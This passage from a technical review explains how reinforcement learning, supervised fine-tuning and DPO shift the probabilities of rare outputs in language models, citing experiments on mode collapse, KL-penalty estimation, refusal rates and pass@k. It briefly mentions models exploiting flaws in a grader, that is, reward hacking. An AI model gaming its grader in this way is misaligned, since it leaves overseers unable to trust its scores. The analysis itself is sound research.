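| 0.05 | $2.1 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.002 | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 48,000 |
| 0.01 | $3.7 \times 10^{-47}$ | practically 0 | $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | $5 \times 10^{-438}$ | practically 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,000 |

### Why training stops far from the optimum

The figures in the table describe perfect optimisation. Real training takes a limited number of steps, and each step uses a limited number of sampled responses. Policy-gradient methods, the standard family, adjust the model in the direction that raises its average reward, $\bar{R} = \sum_y Q(y)R(y)$. To see what that does to one response, suppose for simplicity that every whole response has its own free logit $z_y$. Raising $z_y$ increases $Q(y)$ at the rate $Q(y)(1 - Q(y))$ and lowers every other probability $Q(u)$ at the rate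 $Q(u)Q(y)$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial z_y} = Q(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar{R}\bigr)$$

Because of the factor $Q(y)$, training pushes far less on rare responses than on common ones. A bad behaviour at $10^{-3}$ is pushed down a thousand times harder than an equally bad one at $10^{-6}$. The push weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer, so each halving of its probability takes about twice as much training as the one before. Going from $10^{-3}$ to the optimum of $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ would take roughly 22,000 times as much training as the first halving.

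The pull back towards the reference model also weakens as an answer becomes rare, like the reverse-KL gradient in distillation. If a good answer falls from 10% to $10^{-9}$ during training with $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty raises its logit with a gradient of only about $10^{-9}$. The answer would be more probable again at the optimum, but no training run lasts long enough to get there.

Among correct answers, the factor $Q(y)$ widens the lead of whichever is already most probable. Suppose a model gives 60% to one correct answer, 20% to a second correct answer and 20% to a wrong one. The small-$\beta$ optimum keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct answers, giving them 75% and 25%. If training instead follows the exact push above, with no penalty, until 99% of answers are correct, the two end at about 90% and 9%, a ratio of ten to one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse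 in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of collapse to the average-reward objective and proposes scaling by the inverse of an outcome's probability, which would offset the factor.

A small experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this account. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and rewarded it for either answer. Since both answers earned the same reward, the optimum would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Across a range of $\beta$ and several random seeds, every run but one ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain those runs, but not any that settled on 2.

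### Responses that training never samples

The formula for the push is an average over all possible responses. In practice, training estimates it from a batch of $n$ sampled responses with rewards $R_i$:

$$\text{push on } z_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - b)\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i = y] - Q(y)\bigr)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if sample $i$ is the response $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise. If $y$ does not appear in the batch, every indicator is zero, which leaves $-Q(y)$ times the average of $R_i - b$. That average is zero when $b$ is the batch's own mean reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses the mean reward of each group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. Training on a group therefore does not directly lower or raise the probability of a response that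 is absent from it, however harmful or good that response is.

A behaviour can escape punishment if it is so rare that the model never produces it during training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models for 250 steps with a batch size of 256 and five responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, that makes 320,000 responses. A behaviour with a probability of $10^{-4}$ would appear about 32 times, enough to receive some punishment. One with a probability of $10^{-6}$ would have a 73% chance of never appearing.

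The same limit applies to good answers. With $\beta = 0.05$, a correct answer with probability $10^{-10}$ and a reward advantage of 1 would rise to almost 5% at the optimum. But no realistic run will sample that answer, so the optimum can't be used to predict how its probability will change.

A language model's responses share parameters rather than each having an independent logit. Punishing one insult can therefore lower the probability of thousands of similar insults that training never sampled. Other updates can raise the probability of an unsampled behaviour that shares features with a rewarded one. This rise wouldn't show up in the sampled rewards until the behaviour became common enough to be sampled.

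In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied models that find a path between two points of a network, a task simple enough for proofs. They proved that with a reward of 1 for a valid path, 0 for an invalid one, no baseline and no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss equals the loss of ordinary fine-tuning on the valid paths the model has just sampled. Invalid paths contribute nothing to this loss, so they lose probability only because the valid ones gain it. In this setting, training drives the probability of wrong steps towards zero, but it also keeps reducing the variety of correct paths after the model has reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. The proofs assume that each step depends only on the current point and the destination, which was true of their one-layer model but should not be expected of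 a chatbot.

### Small penalties and models that cannot fit the target

Some developers drop the KL penalty. If the grader gives only 0 or 1, a model that always repeats one correct answer then scores the same as a model that spreads its probability over every correct answer. Any penalty above zero gives the objective a single optimum. As the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, that optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among correct answers unchanged, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls the filtered model.

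The strictness of the target depends on the reference model's accuracy as well as on $\beta$. By the paper's calculation, an optimum that is correct 90% of the time requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time.

Whether training can reach the filtered model depends on the model family. The paper tests this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. In the trained model, the third token depends only on the second, so the model cannot represent the rule. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the mass on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on a single one of them. The filtered model gives about half its mass to the other six valid sequences, which training left with almost none. Training at small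 $\beta$ still collapsed when the third token could depend on both earlier ones, which let the model represent the target exactly. Starting from a solution found at a larger $\beta$ reduced the problem considerably, so part of the collapse came from the optimization path. With only 27 possible sequences, the example shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in a large model.

Developers still have a practical reason to choose small values of $\beta$. Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1, and smaller values gave higher scores.

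### Errors in the KL penalty

Computing the KL exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so training software estimates it from sampled responses. The plain estimate, K1, is $\log(Q(y)/P_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for a sampled response $y$. A second estimate, K3, adds the term $P_{\text{ref}}(y)/Q(y) - 1$ to K1, which averages to zero but usually reduces noise. Both estimates give the right KL on average. Many programs then use automatic differentiation on the estimate to compute how to change the parameters, as they would for any other loss.

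Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this last step gives the wrong gradient. The KL depends on the parameters through both the log-ratio and which responses the model samples, but automatic differentiation of the estimate accounts only for the log-ratio. For K1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. For K3, it averages to the gradient of the forward KL, $KL(P_{\text{ref}}\|Q)$. In a small, exactly solvable example, training with K3 converged to the optimum for a forward penalty.

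Published descriptions of GRPO use K3 in this way. A developer who sets $\beta = 0.1$ and expects the reverse-KL optimum, with 45 occurrences per billion, may in effect be training toward the forward-KL optimum, with 91,000 per billion. Neither figure is a forecast. For text, programs apply K3 to each token, given a prefix that the model wrote, and Tang and Munos note that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole texts. The forward penalty also protects a rare output mainly through the ratio $P_{\text{ref}}/Q$, which is very large for that output but is computed only when the model samples it.

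An alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward and let the policy gradient handle it. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations:

| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient of the intended KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Wrong (averages to zero) | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Wrong (forward KL per token) | Stable |

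At $\beta = 0.05$, putting K1 in the reward gave both models higher accuracy than putting K3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gain was 6.21% on mathematics, which it was trained on, and 19.06% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Shah and colleagues did not count rare behaviours, so the thousandfold differences that the formulas predict remain untested in language models.

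### Training towards every good answer

Several groups have changed the objective so that it no longer favours a few answers. GX-Chen and colleagues correct the reward itself, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch, it picks as an anchor $z$ the response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward passes a threshold. Every response $y$ that passes then receives the reward

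$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(z)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $P_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses end up with the same probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, a good response a thousand times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.69.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often and still answered in the required format. On open-ended chat questions, GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method. The version of MARA with a forward KL penalty scored slightly lower on the reward used in training (15.33 against 15.56) but higher on a separate reward model (1.60 against 1.28, each with a standard error of about 0.1). It also gave more functionally distinct answers (4.62 against 3.88). On a measure of variety in meaning, MARA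 and RLOO scored almost the same (0.193 and 0.192), and both scored below the untrained model (0.220). In drug design, MARA found somewhat more high-reward molecules than the existing method in all four comparisons, but it did not consistently increase broad structural variety.

MARA gives its bonus to any response that passes the threshold, including those the grader approves by mistake. A rare harmful response approved this way would stay rare at the optimum of the ordinary objective, but MARA would raise its probability towards that of the most common good response. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this.

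Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model as an explicit target. An unmasked language model's reverse KL to this target is always infinite, as it is to a training corpus, so they use α-divergences, a family with a parameter that moves between forward KL and reverse KL. On a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, models trained with settings nearer forward KL solved a wider range of problems, and the method achieved the best coverage of those they compared. This wider coverage came with lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of single attempts succeeded.

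The three-token example shows how large this trade-off can be when a model cannot represent its target. The best forward-KL fit to the filtered model produced valid output only 39% of the time, barely above the reference model's 35%, while KL-penalised training raised validity to almost 100% by making the model repeat itself.

Reports on larger models disagree about the drawbacks of preserving variety. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, reports that removing the KL penalty, weakening it over time or replacing reverse KL with forward KL can widen the range of solutions, but that these changes often make training unstable, encourage models to exploit flaws in the grader, or lower single-attempt accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which forward KL improved accuracy for both single and multiple attempts. In the path-finding study,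 Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. They also found that Q-learning, which trains the logits to predict future reward, could preserve variety at full training accuracy, as long as it received rewards for individual steps.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL itself and propose a method called DMPO. It gives each answer in a sampled group a target share of probability that rises exponentially with the answer's reward, and adds a penalty when the model's relative probabilities differ from these targets. In their tests, variety came with better results. DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and gained 2.0% on mathematics.

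Their diagnosis is less convincing than their results. They argue that GRPO in effect minimises a reverse KL to a target that contains only the highest-reward answer. If that is the target, forward KL would select the same answer, and the fault lies in the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues maintain. DMPO changes both the target and the divergence, so its gains could come from either change. It also replaces forward KL with squared error to keep training stable, and squared error barely penalises the loss of a rare answer. Dropping an answer with a target share of 1% adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared errors, and an answer that never appears in the sampled group has no target share.

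## What supervised and preference fine-tuning do to a rare behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Preference fine-tuning trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers commonly run one after the other, before or instead of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning barely lowers the probability of a behaviour that is already rare. Preference fine-tuning can sharply lower the probability of a rare answer, but it also moves probability between other answers and can make some outputs that nobody chose more likely.

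### What a narrow dataset leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning is mass-covering only for the example answers in its dataset. As in pretraining, the forward KL has no term for other answers, so the loss doesn't penalise the model for losing them. It even falls slightly when probability moves from such an answer to the examples.

The size of the push towards zero follows from the loss for one observed token $v^*$:

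$$L = -\log P(v^*) = -z_{v^*} + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = v^*]$$

where the indicator is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the rest. Training moves each logit against this gradient. The observed token's logit rises in proportion to $1 - P(v^*)$, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability. Training therefore pushes down a token at 0.1 a thousand times harder than one at $10^{-4}$. As in reinforcement learning, the push fades as the token becomes rare, and it never takes the probability all the way to zero.

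A rare token also loses probability when the observed token's logit rises, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the observed token and its main rival each start just below 0.5 and a third token has $10^{-4}$. If training repeats the example until the observed token reaches 0.99, the rival falls about fiftyfold, to 0.01, but the rare token falls only fivefold, to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Almost none of the rare token's drop comes from the gradient on its own logit. Once the model matches the examples, only that gradient still lowers the rare token's probability, and halving a probability of $10^{-4}$ then takes roughly a thousand times as many steps as halving 0.1.

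Behaviours that are common in the base model but absent from the examples should therefore disappear quickly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tested this with an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several equivalent expansions. They pretrained transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expansions, with no penalty on the rest. In the main experiment, which kept three of every six expansions, the models at first used the omitted ones about half the time, and that share fell to near zero at every level of the grammar. These shares come from sampled text, so they can't show how small the remaining probability was.

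The models' internal representations of the deleted expansions lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, the models could still use a deleted expansion in the preceding text to predict what came next. The time taken to suppress the expansions scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, and the time taken to lose the representations scaled with its inverse square, which Luo and colleagues attribute to slow random drift in the weights. They saw a similar gap between suppression and loss in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

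### Effects on behaviours outside the data

The gradient above treats every logit as free, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe how one training step on prompt $x$ changes the model's predictions for another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log Q(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient derived above. $K$ measures how similarly the logits for the two prompts depend on the weights, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Training on $x$ barely changes the answers to $x'$ when $K$ is close to zero, but the update carries over to them when $K$ is large.

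Their simplest demonstration uses a classifier of handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when it sees a similar-looking 9. They suggest that the same effect may explain some false statements by language models, where a model answers one question with a phrase or fact it learned from the answer to another. A rare behaviour that never appeared in the fine-tuning data can therefore become more or less common, depending on what it shares with the examples. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

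### Loss of variety across six models

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much variety six models lost. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, then sampled ten responses to each test prompt. One test asked for endings to 100 short stories, and the other used 129 short questions and requests. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the responses to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases, with higher scores meaning more repetition. The table also includes TOFU, a modified loss function they designed to preserve variety.

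| Model | Stories: before | Stories: standard loss | Stories: TOFU | Questions: before | Questions: standard loss | Questions: TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 |
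| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 |

The standard loss increased repetition in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the exception, Qwen3 on stories, to that model's earlier post-training. Quality rose as variety fell. For Mistral, a judge model's average score for the stories went from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. When they asked the fine-tuned Mistral ten times for a funny joke, four answers were about a chicken at a séance and three were about why scientists don't trust atoms.

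Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes: the model learns too little from infrequent patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets some of what it knew before. To separate these causes, they tested a loss aimed at each. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so infrequent patterns count for more. GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization) limits how much training lowers the probability of tokens that the examples do not show. On stories, focal loss lowered Mistral's overlap from 22.5 to 16.8, and GEM to 14.3.

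Both losses helped, which is consistent with the proposed explanation, but neither result measures neglect or forgetting directly. A loss can increase variety for reasons other than the one its designers had in mind. The tests also sampled with top-p at 0.9, which removes much of the tail, so the scores measure variety among fairly common outputs.

### A loss that pushes less on the tail

TOFU, short for Tempered Focal, combines the two ideas. Its gradient is

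$$g(P(v^*))\,\bigl(P_\tau(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = v^*]\bigr), \qquad P_\tau(v) \propto P(v)^{1/\tau}$$

Klypa and Cherednichenko chose $\tau = 0.8$, which makes the exponent 1.25. Ignoring the rescaling that makes $P_\tau$ sum to one, an unobserved token with probability $10^{-4}$ gets a push of $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the usual amount, while one with probability 0.1 keeps more than half of its usual push. The factor $g$ comes from focal loss. At their settings, $g$ is about 0.004 when the model gives the observed token a probability of 0.9 and about 1.3 when that probability is 0.1, so training concentrates on tokens that the model underestimates.

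On the short questions, TOFU roughly halved the overlap that the standard loss produced, with quality scores at most 0.3 lower. However, it only delays the disappearance of behaviours absent from the examples. The tempered part of TOFU comes from GEM's loss, whose optimum is a flattened version of the example distribution, and flattening leaves a probability of zero at zero. TOFU therefore protects these behaviours only if training stops well before the optimum, as fine-tuning normally does.

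A loss that preserves rare outputs can also preserve harmful answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested this by counting how often each model failed to refuse requests from two sets of harmful requests. The rates below are for the two models they class as safe.

| Test and model | Standard loss | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Instruct, Qwen3 | 54.4% | 61.9% | 56.8% |
| Malicious Instruct, Phi-4 | 49.3% | 56.7% | 52.4% |
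| HarmBench, Qwen3 | 82.2% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| HarmBench, Phi-4 | 79.4% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

They conclude that TOFU adds no new vulnerability. The differences for TOFU are small and go in both directions, which is compatible with that conclusion, but they are reported without error margins. GEM raised the rate in all four comparisons, by more than seven percentage points in two of them.

### How DPO pushes down rejected answers

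Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common form of preference fine-tuning. It uses pairs that contain a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt, and needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{Q(y^+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{Q(y^-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Its inventors derived this from the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio standing in for the reward. Each step pushes $\log Q(y^+)$ up and $\log Q(y^-)$ down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

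Within the rejected answer, the push on each logit is the supervised push with its sign reversed. The rejected token's logit falls in proportion to $1 - P(v)$, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's probability. The push on a rejected token with probability $10^{-4}$ is therefore close to its maximum. Ignoring the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, it is about ten thousand times stronger than the supervised push on an absent token with the same probability.

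The push weakens only as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the two log-ratios differ by 10 nats, and to 0.007 at 50 nats. A 50-nat difference means that the probability of the preferred answer has grown by a factor of $5 \times 10^{21}$ relative to that of the rejected one. DPO can therefore make a rejected answer far rarer than supervised fine-tuning would, provided that the answer is in the dataset.

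In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues classed negative gradients and on-policy sampling, in which the model generates its own training answers, as mode-seeking. They argued that both can move probability between particular outputs faster than maximum likelihood can.

### When the preferred answer also loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's probability. They trained three models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes"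 cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

This could not happen with one-token answers if training could change each logit independently. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the gradients on all other tokens' logits would cancel, and training would raise the preferred token's logit and lower the rejected token's by the same amount. In a real model, each logit is the inner product of a context vector and a token vector. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also changes the logits of other tokens.

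In a made-up example, "No" has the vector (−1, 0), "Never" has (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" has (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Adding this to the context vector lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, so the gap between them widens, as DPO requires. It also raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5. The subtraction largely cancels the meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and what remains happens to point towards "Yes".

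The same effect can make harmful answers more common. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

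Displacement does not always occur. Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two answers in each pair were. On general preference data, training on the most similar pairs lowered the probability of preferred answers, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. When they kept only the 5% least similar pairs of the safety data, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

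### How probability collects on the likeliest output

Another mechanism operates in longer answers, where the preferred and rejected answers no longer share a context once they diverge. No matching gradient then cancels the upward push on the other tokens. The push on each token is proportional to its probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

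Suppose four tokens have free logits and the probabilities below, and training applies one negative step of size 1 to token D.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| After | 0.799 | 0.138 | 0.063 | 0.00002 |

D could lose at most 0.0001 in probability, but A gained almost 0.1, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland show that squeezing is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the distribution is already peaked. It should therefore be worse when people or another model wrote the rejected answers than when the model being trained wrote them. They also report that every answer they tracked during DPO lost probability, including rewordings of the preferred answers. They suggest that the probability goes to whatever output was already most likely, which might explain why some models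 repeat phrases after DPO.

A rare behaviour that no one listed as rejected can thus become rarer through squeezing, or more common if displacement favours it. Squeezing may also matter outside DPO, since negative gradients also occur in GRPO and in methods for making models forget specific material (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, 2025). However, the analysis covers a single update, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that the effect may not persist over a whole training run, where negative updates interact with positive ones.

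### Preference data favour typical text

Even with perfect optimisation, preference training could narrow a model's output if the people who rate answers favour familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The study took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by its log-probability under two base models. More probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on log-probability was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

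If the reward includes $\alpha \log P_{\text{ref}}(y)$ on top of an answer's true merit $R(y)$, the optimum of KL-penalised training becomes

$$P_\beta(y) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without this bias, two equally good answers would keep the ratio they had in the reference model. With the bias, an answer that was a thousand times less likely than the other becomes a million times less likely at $\alpha = \beta$ and a billion times less likely at $\alpha = 2\beta$. DPO has the same bias because its loss is derived from the same optimum.

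The measured weights can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since the more typical one may be clearer or better organised. The data are therefore evidence of a preference for typical text, but they don't show how much of that preference is bias.

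### Which stage narrows the output most

Researchers disagree about whether supervised or preference fine-tuning removes more variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Klypa and Cherednichenko found a clear loss of diversity from supervised fine-tuning but did not test DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also reports that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied output than their target.

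Together, these effects can make a model return the same option almost every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and found that more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some targets, the logits of two options differed by more than 14 nats, which makes one over a million times as likely as the other under direct sampling.

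## Which solutions are kept and lost when models are trained to reason

Fine-tuning's effect on a rare behaviour is hard to measure in ordinary text, because someone has to judge whether each response shows the behaviour. Mathematics and programming problems are easier to study, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Researchers can therefore sample thousands of responses to one problem and count the correct ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same check to set the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

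Models trained to reason solve more problems on the first attempt than the models they started from. With hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, however, many of them solve fewer, because some correct solutions have become too rare to find.

### How two pass@k curves can cross

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If one answer to problem $x$ is correct with probability $s(x)$, and there are $M$ problems, then

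$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_x \left[1 - (1 - s(x))^k\right]$$

Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct answers $c$, and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 256 answers to a problem are correct, its estimated pass@16 is about 12%.

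At $k = 1$ the score is the average success rate, which a model can raise by becoming very reliable on some problems. At large $k$ that reliability adds little, and the score depends mainly on how many problems have a success probability of at least roughly $1/k$. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while its trained version solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

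| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Wu and colleagues prove that, for KL-penalised training with rewards of 0 and 1, every correct answer is at least as likely at the optimum as before training, so pass@k cannot fall at any $k$. If the pass@k curves for the model before and after training do cross, it must be because real training departs from that optimum.

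### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images, using up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

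The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The version trained to reason solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. On a sample of coding problems, a trained model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

The losses grew as training continued. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems held out from training:

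| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 256 attempts in Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms, three of the six trained models scored slightly above the base model on the same olympiad problems (by 0.1 to 0.6 points), and all six did on the easier MATH500 set. These results don't support their statement that base models overtook trained ones on every benchmark. The GRPO scores in that comparison equal those in the table after 150 steps, so the six runs may have stopped before the larger losses appeared.

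Sampling at a higher temperature did not recover the lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. A penalty that small restrains a model very little, which might explain why it didn't help but doesn't explain why pass@128 fell.

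*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before training but correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. A single sample from it was correct 23.5% of the time, so these solutions were not rare, and greedy decoding had understated the model's ability.

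### Counting questions gained and lost

Training can make a model solve some new problems and stop solving as many others while its average score stays the same. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the starting and trained models question by question. A question is preserved if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the starting model does, and never solved if neither does. They call gains "expansion" and losses "shrinkage".

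The categories depend on the number of attempts. Most models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on other subjects, including science, code and factual questions. OLMo 2 had only 256.

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
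| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR 7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the differences could easily be due to chance. Even if training had changed nothing, each model would by chance solve some questions that the other missed, and each of those questions would be equally likely to count as a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 16 against 23 would then occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 83 against 104 about one time in seven. A split as uneven as 48 against 175 would almost never occur. The evidence for a net loss is therefore very strong for ProRL and Skywork, good for the two AceReason models, and weak for the other three.

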